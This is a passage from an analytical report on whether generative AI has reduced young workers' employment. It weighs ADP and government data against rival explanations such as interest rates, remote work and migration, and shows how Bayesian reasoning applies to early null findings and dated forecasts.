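The Nordic studies make it less likely that AI reduces young people's employment everywhere by as much as the ADP figures suggest, but they do not show that the American gap is an artifact of ADP's data.

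### When the young-worker gap became visible

The history of this gap helps separate the detection delay caused by statistical noise from delay with other causes. The ADP regression has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a gap must reach about 7 points to be statistically significant and about 10 points to have an 80 percent chance of detection. If the gap grew steadily from zero in November 2022 to 17.9 points in June 2026, it passed those levels in about April and November 2024. It may have passed them earlier, because ADP's gap relative to 2022 already averaged about 13 points in 2024.

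| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Claims risk starts rising in exposed occupations, according to Frank and colleagues |
| After November 2022 | Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs falls behind in the ADP data |
| April to November 2024 | The ADP gap probably becomes large enough to detect |
| August 2025 | First publication of the ADP study, with data to July 2025 |
| January 2026 | Atkinson and Yamco report a smaller decline in the CPS, with data to September 2025 |
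| May 2026 | Tucker finds a decline in government wage records, with data to mid-2025 |
| August 2026 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19 percent shortfall, with data to June 2026 |
| September 2026 | *Graduating into Disruption* reports lower employment and pay among exposed graduates |

The public learned of the gap on August 26, 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when Fortune (2025) covered the first version of the study. The gap took about a year and a half to two years of that time to exceed the noise, and the delay in the ADP records added only about a month. For most of the remaining 9 to 16 months, the evidence was probably already in the data, but nobody had published the comparison.

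A monthly dashboard could eliminate much of that last delay next time. It would also create more false alarms unless analysts chose the age group and cutoff in advance.

Government evidence took longer. Tucker's paper appeared about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release and nearly a year after the last quarter it covers. The wage records usually lag by four to six months, so analysis and publication took the rest of that year. The CPS was hardly faster. In Dominski and colleagues' comparison, the decline among workers under 30 became statistically significant only when data for the first quarter of 2026 were added.

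### Better data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal source as frequent records of all employment with each worker's age and occupation. The United States could come close by requiring employers to add an occupation to the wage records they already file for unemployment insurance. This would remove the bias from studying one company's clients and the dilution in Tucker's industry comparison, where a 20 percent loss in exposed jobs could look like 8 percent. If employers coded jobs inconsistently, the errors would bring back some of the dilution.

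Getting the records sooner would require more frequent filing, not just adding occupation to them. Norway's registers supply new data each month, which Hernæs and Kostøl use to update a public dashboard.

Linking employment records to data on which firms use AI would address the variation between occupations that limits the ADP estimates. Researchers could compare bookkeepers at firms that use AI with bookkeepers at firms that don't, and a shock to the whole occupation, such as a change in tax law, would affect both groups. In the earlier example of 50 exposed and 50 unexposed occupations, variation between occupations contributed 0.30 points to the standard error of the unemployment gap, and sampling contributed 0.10. Without the variation between occupations, the minimum detectable effect would fall from 0.89 to 0.28 points.

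That is the best case, since firms that adopt AI differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare adopters with other firms because ADP anonymizes its clients. They compared states instead and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most. The decline was smallest in the states that use it least. The Census Bureau already asks firms about AI, so it could link their answers to its own employment records without a new survey.

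A larger CPS sample would reduce only sampling error and would be expensive. Lowering the minimum detectable rise in graduates' summer unemployment from 2 percentage points to 1 would take about four times as many households. The $10 million requested in the Senate letter would have to pay for additional interviews every month.

A cheaper change, which would not require a larger sample, would be to ask unemployed people in the CPS what kind of job they are looking for as well as what their last job was. Graduates who never found a first job in their field would then count among that field's unemployed.

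## Separating AI from interest rates, trade, migration and other shocks

When an analyst compares AI-exposed workers with less exposed ones, any other shock that hit the exposed group harder becomes part of the estimate. Random differences between occupations tend to cancel as the number of occupations grows, but a rival shock concentrated in the same occupations does not:

expected estimate = effect of AI + (effect of the rival shock × extra exposure to it in the AI-exposed group).

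A larger sample does not reduce the bias from other shocks. Suppose AI has lowered employment in exposed occupations by 5 percent relative to other occupations, and an unrelated shock has lowered it by another 3 percent. Estimates that don't separate the two will center on 8 percent. With a standard error of 3 points, the 95 percent interval will contain the true AI effect about 83 percent of the time. Nine times as much independent data would cut the standard error to 1 point but leave the estimates centered on 8 percent, so the interval would contain the true effect only about 15 percent of the time.

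To separate AI's effects from those of another shock, an analyst has to measure the other shock directly or identify where their effects should differ, such as in when the losses began or which workers bore them.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by summer 2023. Higher rates make investment more expensive, so employers create fewer openings. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) explains that young people depend on those openings more than anyone else. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5 percent in spring 2023 to 8.2 percent in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*.

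*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that interest rates most plausibly explain the slump among young workers in exposed jobs. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI products. In 238 million US job postings, they found that openings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. They also point out that almost half of the fall in young employment among software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganized around AI by then, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT's programming interface only that March and did not release a business version until August.

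This is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but weaker evidence that interest rates did. Postings peaked around the time of the first rate rise, and rate rises usually take months to affect hiring. The objection that employers could not have responded to AI so quickly therefore applies to interest rates too, unless employers were anticipating the later rises.

Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, which Iscenko and Curto Millet take as a sign that these occupations are sensitive to downturns. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP's payroll records that hiring fell less in exposed jobs during the pandemic.

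Another part of the argument is that exposed jobs are concentrated in rate-sensitive sectors. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. This overlap is too small to explain the whole gap among young workers. If higher rates cut young employment by 10 percent in those sectors and nowhere else, young employment would fall about 3.6 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Young employment in those sectors would have had to fall by half to produce the 18-point gap in the ADP regression.

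Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied with estimates by Gregor Zens and co-authors of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. By these estimates, AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates than others on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate rises do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Both readings could be right if the jobs that older technology could automate are not the ones exposed to language models.

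Adjusting for this measure barely changes the ADP estimate. But the measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020, mainly reflects their effects on goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from older ones. Meng and Chen point out that the reply does not rule out an effect of monetary policy.

In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conceded that factors other than AI were at least partly responsible for the losses before 2024. They compared more and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. In that comparison, the decline becomes notable only in 2024. Many more employers were using capable models by then, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline. However, their August 2026 paper reports that the within-firm estimates are sensitive to how they process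 the data.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12 percent fall in the most exposed industries, monetary policy would account for up to 3 points, leaving about 9 for AI and everything else.

The ADP gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, even though rates stabilized and then fell. Unemployment has also moved against exposed workers, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that extends Eckhardt and Goldschlag's comparison. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.64 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of workers than in the least exposed fifth. By 2026, the rises since 2022 were 0.77 points for the most exposed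 and 0.85 for the least. The difference had shrunk by more than half a point, to 0.08, although a change of that size could be chance.

### Why the young lose ground in any hiring slowdown

A general hiring slowdown could produce a gap among young workers without a comparable one among older workers, so this pattern does not by itself show that AI is replacing juniors. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25 percent, because a quarter of its members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

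A much milder slowdown could produce a gap as large as ADP's. Suppose everyone joins at 22, and hiring in exposed jobs falls by a fraction *h* relative to other jobs. After *t* years, for up to four years,

relative loss among workers aged 22 to 25 = *h* × *t*/4.

About 3.6 years passed between November 2022 and June 2026, so a fall of only about 21 percent in relative hiring would produce a 19 percent shortfall.

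Brynjolfsson and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that the aging effect explains their result. The rate at which workers aged out of the group did not change much. They also found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new hires. Even so, the aging effect makes the contrast between age groups weaker evidence of an AI effect than it first appears.

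Past recessions are a further reason for caution about attributing the recent relative decline in young workers' employment to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also by Meng and Chen, compares the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In recent CPS data, this gives a relative shortfall of 12 to 13 percent. Similar relative declines appear around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before employers could have replaced workers with language models.

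The figures behind those declines differ, however. In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed jobs fell for both age groups. In the recent CPS data, the number of young workers in exposed jobs has hardly changed, while the estimate for older workers is positive but imprecise. The gap between the age groups doesn't reveal this difference, because a 15 percent loss among the young and a 5 percent loss among older workers produce the same 10-point gap as no change among the young and a 10 percent gain among older workers.

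Job-finding rates also suggest that the recent slowdown differs from an ordinary recession. In a Richmond Fed brief, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) compared people who are almost always employed with people who are unemployed more often. In the Great Recession, the job-finding rate fell by 19 points in the first group and 10 in the second. In the recent slowdown, it fell by 13 and 2 points, a more lopsided pattern than in any earlier recession they examined. Other changes specific to white-collar hiring could produce the same pattern, so it does not by itself point to AI.

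Another estimate attributes less of the rise in youth unemployment to AI than to a general shortage of job openings. According to Fast Company Middle East, research by Rodgers and Kassens for the St. Louis Fed found that job scarcity raised unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 by 2.9 percentage points between April 2023 and late 2025. The same research found that a shift in demand toward workers with AI skills raised it by 1.1 points. But if AI was one reason employers had fewer openings, the scarcity figure probably includes that part of AI's effect.

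### Over-hiring in technology

Technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic, so some of the later weakness in programming jobs may be a correction. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 could also have weakened programming employment, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development immediately.

The technology sector is probably too small, and its decline too slight, to explain much of the problem facing graduates. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, the sector employs about a tenth of young college graduates, and its employment has fallen by only 0.7 percent since 2023.

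The ADP results do not depend on technology jobs or firms either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, the estimate for young workers hardly changed, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. These tests would not detect over-hiring by banks, consultancies and other office employers. But exposed jobs had already lost their pandemic gains by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years.

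### Remote work

Remote work is harder to separate from AI because many of the same jobs are suited to both. *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (The Irish Times, 2026) explains that early-career workers need more supervision than experienced colleagues. If supervision is harder remotely, employers have a reason to hire fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) among recent studies suggesting that remote work may harm young workers' prospects.

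*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*, the fall in the early-career share of new hires was more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI. That share began falling in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

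Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find the same in the ADP data. The table shows how far employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, among firms followed since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of postings offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
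| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and education | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap by at most 2.7 points. The estimate in the last row is much smaller mainly because it adjusts for education, which alone roughly halves the estimate. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer statistically significant, and its 95 percent interval runs from a relative loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

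Brynjolfsson and colleagues probably reached a different result from Lambert and Schindler because they used different data. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. But the ADP version defines juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and measured seniority by role.

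Few occupations can help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, because only two in the least AI-exposed fifth can be done from home. The best evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation comes from exposed jobs usually done on site, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in those jobs than in less exposed on-site jobs.

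When two explanations are correlated, the standard error of each one's separate effect rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²), where *r* is their correlation. The standard error is 1.7 times as large with a correlation of 0.8 and 2.3 times as large with a correlation of 0.9.

Separating the effects of remote work and AI may be the wrong goal. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (by the economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning) argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks that machines could then take over. If so, the two causes worked together, and adjusting for remote work would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

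### Tariffs, energy prices and migration

The rival explanations so far could make AI look more harmful than it is, but shocks that hit workers less exposed to AI can hide its effects. Brookings says that differences between occupations, such as exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, could distort comparisons based on AI exposure.

Tariffs directly affect factories and firms that move or sell imported goods, and higher energy prices directly affect transportation and heavy industry. Most workers in these industries have low AI exposure. If such a shock lowered employment by 3 percent among less exposed workers while AI lowered it by 5 percent among exposed workers, the gap between the two groups would be only 2 points and would understate AI's effect. Trade and energy shocks could also cause the gap to overstate AI's effect if they made employers everywhere too uncertain to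 hire, which would hurt young people who have yet to find office jobs.

Lower immigration can distort estimates of AI's effect differently depending on whether the analyst measures employment or unemployment. If fewer immigrants arrive to work in construction and restaurants, where jobs are less exposed to AI, employment there falls for lack of workers. This narrows the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs, which could hide displacement by AI. But the remaining workers in the less exposed jobs can find work more easily, so their unemployment falls. Unemployment among exposed workers then looks high by comparison, which could be mistaken for an AI shock.

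Migration also affects how the Census Bureau weights its surveys. The Bureau changed its method of estimating immigration for the 2024 American Community Survey, and the effect was especially large among young workers in education, health and public administration. Among these workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth in the least exposed fifth of occupations was 16 points higher in the unweighted responses than in the weighted.

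### A shrinking labor force

Slower growth in the labor force also reduces the number of jobs that employers need to add to keep unemployment steady. Economists call this number break-even job growth. Ignoring the difference between counting jobs and counting people,

break-even job growth = change in the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate).

The table applies this to an unemployment rate of 4 percent. The middle rows use the past year's labor force figures before and after BLS adjusted them for new population estimates.

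| Labor force | Change per month | Break-even job growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, for illustration | +150,000 | +144,000 |
| Past year, adjusted series | +28,000 | +27,000 |
| Past year, official series | −83,000 | −80,000 |
| November 2026 alone | −178,000 | −171,000 |

Payrolls grew by an average of 48,000 a month in the year before October 2026. In the adjusted series, which is the better guide, the break-even rate is 27,000 a month, so this growth is compatible with falling unemployment. If the labor force had been growing by 150,000 a month, the same job growth would have raised the unemployment rate by about 0.7 percentage points in a year.

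In November 2026, payrolls fell by 6,000, but the unemployment rate also fell, to 4.0 percent. The unrounded rate fell by 0.11 points and the labor force shrank by 178,000, which implies that roughly 195,000 fewer people were unemployed while household employment barely changed. All these monthly changes are within sampling error, but they show how unemployment can fall without job growth.

Slower labor force growth could hide a large AI shock. Suppose AI eliminated 100,000 jobs a month, while retirements and lower immigration reduced monthly labor force growth by 104,000. The unemployment rate would stay the same. An observer who saw weak payrolls and steady unemployment could reasonably conclude that employers had run out of people to hire.

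Wages can help distinguish a shortage of workers, which should push pay up, from weak demand, which should hold it down. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November, less than the inflation rate of 3.7 percent. Heather Long, the chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, called this the slowest wage growth in over five years. Slow wage growth fits weak demand better than a shortage, but it does not show whether AI, interest rates or something else weakened demand.

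People who stop looking for work can also distort comparisons between groups. In *AI and Young Adult Jobs*, Ozimek and Goldschlag criticize the case for AI displacement among graduates because it relies only on the unemployment rate. If graduates keep searching after losing a job while others give up, the unemployment rate will rise more among graduates even if both groups have lost the same share of jobs.

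### The "missing jobs" estimate

Some analysts compare employment with its earlier trend instead of using the unemployment rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute that white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the 33.4 million it would have reached if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. That gap is less than half of the roughly 3.6 million jobs that would have disappeared if employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts.

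The estimate is sensitive to the trend because it extends the trend for almost seven years. If underlying growth had slowed by 0.2 percentage points a year since 2019, expected employment would be about 450,000 lower, and the gap would shrink to just over 1 million. A slowdown of about 0.7 points a year would eliminate the gap. Slower labor force growth alone could have reduced the trend by limiting how fast employers could add workers.

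The same report found that white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. These figures do not depend on a trend, so they are better evidence that white-collar work has weakened, although the comparison starts when the labor market was near its strongest. The report lists interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes besides AI.

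In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the broader economy. This difference points more specifically toward AI than the total number of missing jobs does, but many of these industries probably also have a lot of remote work, which could explain some of the difference.

### How much of the fall in job finding is specific to exposed workers

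The Richmond Fed economists tried to separate a general slowdown from one concentrated among AI-exposed workers. Borovičková and Macaluso divided unemployed people by their attachment to work and the AI exposure of their occupation, then followed each group from July 2023 to March 2026. They measured the share who left unemployment each month, whether for a job or to stop searching. The overall rate is

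overall exit rate = sum over groups of (share of the unemployed × exit rate).

The group whose exit rate falls most can still contribute less to the fall in the overall rate than a larger group does. If 15 percent of unemployed people belong to a group whose exit rate falls by 12 percentage points, that group lowers the overall rate by 1.8 points. A group with half of the unemployed and a fall of only 4 points lowers it by 2 points.

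This is roughly what Borovičková and Macaluso found. The rate fell most among steadily employed people from highly exposed occupations, but they contributed at most about a third of the total decline. Less exposed workers accounted for about half, and the largest single contribution came from less exposed people who are unemployed relatively often. Changes in the mix of unemployed people explained less than 3 percent.

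Borovičková and Macaluso interpret the widening gap between groups as mainly an effect of AI, and the common movement as the general state of the economy. Both interpretations are uncertain. If displaced office workers compete for less exposed jobs, part of AI's effect counts as general weakness. But a general slowdown would have hurt exposed workers even without AI, so AI cannot account for all of their contribution.

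A similar gap briefly opened in the early 2000s. Borovičková and Macaluso link it to the spread of personal computers, but it could also have come from the 2001 recession, when young workers in exposed jobs lost ground too.

Their results also show that job-finding rates fell only modestly among new entrants to the labor force. This is compatible with the evidence on young workers, because these rates include only people who have been counted as unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco found that most of the decline among young exposed workers came from fewer people moving directly into jobs from outside the labor force.

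### Jobs that AI creates

AI can also raise demand for other workers, which makes the job losses it causes harder to measure. Suppose it eliminates 300,000 office jobs and creates 300,000 jobs building and equipping data centers. The national payroll count does not change, so it does not show the displacement. If the exposed and less exposed groups each have 40 million workers, employment falls by 0.75 percent in the first and rises by 0.75 percent in the second. A comparison between the groups then shows a gap of 1.5 percentage points, twice the actual loss in the exposed group.

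If AI instead created the new jobs within exposed occupations, neither measure would show any displacement. This may be happening to some extent in software, where SIEPR reports that developer job postings grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. Junior developers could still have lost opportunities if employers wanted only experienced people.

Evidence from employers shows few net losses so far. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The number of jobs gained and lost may still differ, since one large company could cut more jobs than many small ones add.

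SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. This may be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI. Even if AI caused the growth, adopters may have grown partly by taking business from competitors, which then cut jobs. In a comparison of adopters with other firms, those cuts would make AI appear to create more jobs than it did.

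### The China trade shock

Research on how Chinese imports affected American workers shows how long attribution can take after the data exist. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the monthly payroll survey recorded the fall in US manufacturing employment as it happened. But a recession and automation were also reducing factory employment. The best-known study of the effect of imports, by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, appeared in 2013, almost 12 years after China joined and six years after the study's data ended in 2007.

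Autor and his co-authors compared local labor markets in areas that made goods competing with Chinese imports to those in areas that did not. More years of national data would not have separated the effect of these imports from other shocks. The researchers also used China's exports to other rich countries to separate China's growing capacity to export from changes in American demand.

Comparing local areas may work less well for AI because, as Brookings points out, many exposed jobs, such as office administration, are not especially concentrated in particular areas. The comparison is less precise when exposure differs less between places. If exposure varies half as much, the analyst needs four times as many places to get the same standard error.

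In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. But regions with more AI use may also have more remote work and more technology companies, so the same rival explanations apply to these regional differences.

Comparing firms would provide more variation, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and some may stop hiring before they adopt it. Axios reports that one IT services firm told the Federal Reserve it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. A study that dated AI's effect from the firm's first AI purchase would treat that pause as part of its normal hiring trend.

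## How to update on early null findings

A null finding counts against a hypothesis only as far as that hypothesis predicted something else. Bayes' rule makes this precise. In its odds form,

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone thinks a large AI shock is as likely as no shock, so the odds are 1 to 1. A result four times as likely without a shock moves the odds to 4 to 1 against one, a probability of 20 percent. A result that is equally likely either way should change nothing. Abadie's case for informative nulls rests on the same ratio, since a null is surprising only if the study would probably have found an effect.

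### The unemployment gap as a worked example

Meng and Chen's re-estimate of the gap between exposed and unexposed workers shows how much the choice of hypotheses matters. Unemployment rose by 0.21 points more among the exposed, and the width of the 95 percent interval implies a standard error of 0.186 points. If estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for effect A over effect B is

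exp{[(estimate − B)² − (estimate − A)²] / (2 × standard error²)}.

For an effect of 0.3 points against zero, this is

exp[(0.21² − 0.09²) / (2 × 0.186²)] = exp(0.52) ≈ 1.7.

For zero against an effect of 1 point, it is

exp[(0.79² − 0.21²) / (2 × 0.186²)] = exp(8.38) ≈ 4,400.

The same "null" is therefore overwhelming evidence against a 1-point effect and slight evidence for a 0.3-point effect (about 130,000 more unemployed people). Full conversion of saved hours into lost jobs would have raised the average gap by only about 0.09 points, and the estimate is 1.5 times as likely under that hypothesis as under no effect. Lowering one's belief in full conversion because of this result would therefore be a mistake. The Budget Lab employment comparison is better evidence on that question.

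The 4,400 is too large, though, because the standard error leaves out rival shocks that could push the two groups apart. In the placebo period, before generative AI, the gap widened by 0.31 points. Suppose that such drift is as likely to be up as down and has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The total uncertainty is then √(0.186² + 0.3²) = 0.353 points, and the ratio of zero to 1 point becomes

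exp[(0.79² − 0.21²) / (2 × 0.353²)] = exp(2.33) ≈ 10.

The ratio favoring a 0.3-point effect over no effect falls from 1.7 to 1.2. The table applies both versions to an observer who initially assigns a 10 percent probability to a 1-point effect.

| True effect on the gap | Belief before | After, sampling error only | After, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 43% | 51% |
| 0.3 points | 40% | 57% | 48% |
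| 1 point | 10% | 0.002% | 1% |

The drift figure is a judgment based on little more than one placebo, and the answer is sensitive to it. The ratio against a 1-point effect would be about 160 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but less than 3 to 1 with 0.5 points. An observer who expected the placebo's 0.31-point widening to recur would subtract it, leaving an estimate of −0.10 points, which would favor zero over a 0.3-point effect by about 3 to 1.

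The 1-point hypothesis also means a rise that averaged 1 point over the whole period. A 1-point rise in unemployment in only the last six months would barely change that average. With sampling error alone, the estimate is 1.8 times as likely if that late rise occurred as it is if AI had no effect.

### Present effects and future effects

The claim that AI has already displaced many workers is different from the claim that it will. An October overview from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes AI's effect on total employment as probably small for now, and lists the future path of employment among the things researchers do not know.

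How much an early null finding should change a forecast depends on how likely the predicted effects were to show up by now. Suppose an observer gives a 20 percent probability to large job losses by 2030. If they think early signs of such losses would have had a 30 percent chance of showing up by 2026, a null finding lowers the probability to about 15 percent. If they put that chance at 90 percent, it lowers the probability to about 2 percent.

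Adoption is one reason people choose different numbers. SIEPR reports that only about 20 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey use AI, and that 80 percent of executives in an Atlanta Fed survey said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or productivity. If displacement grows in proportion to use, today's data limit how large future effects could be. The top of the interval for the unemployment gap is 0.58 points, so tripling AI use from its average over the period would raise the gap by at most about 1.7 points.

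But displacement may not be proportional to use. Massenkoff and McCrory cite research on "O-ring" production, in which a job's output depends on every task going well. In such a job, automating nine tasks out of ten can make the worker more valuable, because the tenth still needs a person. Employment might not fall until AI can do part of every task. Just before that point, we would see the same null result as if AI were never going to reach it.

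Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has pointed out that there is no occupation in the federal database for which Claude handles every task. He gives this as a reason for the small effects so far. It is a good reason, but it also makes the null findings weaker evidence about later models. Brookings warns that even robust conclusions about current models could quickly become obsolete, and applies the same caution to findings of harm.

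The third assumption concerns delay. Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but SIEPR notes that measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s. Friedman argues that because budgets change yearly and labor contracts last for years, the absence of disruption in 2025 was no evidence of whether it was coming. That conclusion is too strong unless the delay is certain. He also suggested that layoffs and redesigned jobs might not appear until 2026 or 2027. Null findings from those years should count against his argument, because it could never be disproved if its supporters kept postponing the date.

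The record of past forecasts also affects the odds an observer starts with. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent study that rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. This is a reason to start with modest odds that jobs exposed to AI will disappear, although AI, unlike offshoring, becomes more capable every few months.

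### Testing a dated forecast

A forecast with a number and a date is easier to test. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Because he said "could," a lower rate would not strictly prove him wrong. The calculations here treat the warning as a prediction that unemployment will reach at least 10 percent by May 2030.

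The fastest version of the forecast has already failed, because unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, thirteen months after the interview. A steady climb over the full five years has also failed, unless something else lowered unemployment by almost 2 points. A straight line from 4.2 percent in May 2025 to 10 percent in May 2030 passes through 5.9 percent in November 2026, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 4.0 percent for that month. Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large.

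The remaining paths start later and rise faster. In November 2026, 42 months remained until the deadline, and the labor force was 170.5 million. An even climb to 10 percent from then on requires

(10 − 4) / 42 ≈ 0.14 points a month,

or about 244,000 more unemployed people each month. The table compares this with paths on which most of the rise comes late. It assumes that unemployment from other causes stays at 4 percent, and uses the earlier thresholds for the smallest rise the CPS would probably detect (0.32 points after one month and 0.45 points over longer periods).

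| Path to 10 percent in May 2030 | Rate in November 2027 | Rate in November 2028 | When the CPS would probably show it | Months from then to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even climb from December 2026 | 5.7% | 7.4% | March 2027 | 38 |
| AI-caused unemployment doubles every 6 months | 4.2% | 4.8% | July 2028 | 22 |
| AI-caused unemployment doubles every 3 months | 4.0% | 4.1% | June 2029 | 11 |
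| Even climb in the final year only | 4.0% | 4.0% | June 2029 | 11 |

If unemployment climbed evenly to 20 percent, it would rise 0.38 points a month, and the December 2026 survey, due on January 8, would probably show the increase. But Axios described a common expectation that companies would switch to AI agents "gradually and then suddenly," which better fits the paths on which the rise comes later. On those paths, low unemployment in 2027 would be almost as likely if the forecast were right as if it were wrong.

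McCrory made an opposing forecast in July 2026, writing that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). Both forecasts could come true. If AI-caused unemployment doubled every six months, the rate in July 2027 would be only about 4.1 percent. McCrory's forecast is also hard to test, because if unemployment rose, economists would have to agree on whether AI was responsible.

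The job-finding rate is another place to look, because it should fall steeply on any path to 10 percent unemployment. At 10 percent unemployment, about 17 million people would be unemployed, 10 million more than now. If 45 percent of them left unemployment each month, 4.6 million more people than now would have to enter it each month to keep the rate at 10 percent. If the number entering stayed at its present level of about 3.1 million, the share leaving each month would have to fall to about 18 percent. The second route, a collapse in hiring, is more plausible.

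The forecast's claim about entry-level jobs is closer to the evidence, although no official series counts them. Young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations would have to shrink by about 16 percent a year to halve by May 2030. The ADP dashboard showed an annual decline of 3.8 percent in June 2026.

Forecasts also change as people repeat them. SIEPR says Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20 percent, which omits "entry-level," the lower end of his unemployment range and the dates. Amodei has changed his emphasis too. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can expand to fill people's time, and that a month later Amodei again warned of lasting job losses. A fair test uses the original wording and treats later statements as separate forecasts.

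### Why twelve monthly nulls are not twelve pieces of evidence

A year of monthly null findings adds little to the first, because each update reuses most of the same data. Meng and Chen's gap is an average over 38 months. If the next month's gap were one point above that average, the average would rise by only 1/39 of a point, or less than 0.03 points. Even if the monthly samples were independent, the 38-month and 39-month averages would have a correlation of √(38/39), or about 0.99. In fact, the samples share households, and every estimate relies on the same period before ChatGPT.

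If the estimate stayed at 0.21, twelve more months of data would strengthen the evidence against a 1-point effect only from about 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The added months would lower the standard error by at most 13 percent, from 0.186 to 0.162 points, and would not reduce the 0.3 points of drift. An observer who counted each monthly null as fresh evidence of 10 to 1 would wrongly put the odds at a trillion to one after 12 months.

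Repeated testing also creates false alarms. If an analyst tests all the data collected so far at the 5 percent level after each equal-sized batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent by the fifth test and 19 percent by the tenth. With ten independent tests it would be 40 percent, but the chance is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data.

### Many groups and many scores

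Researchers can also choose among age groups, outcomes and exposure scores. Three age groups, two outcomes and five scores make 30 tests. Even if AI had no effect, an average of 1.5 of them would be significant at the 5 percent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79 percent.

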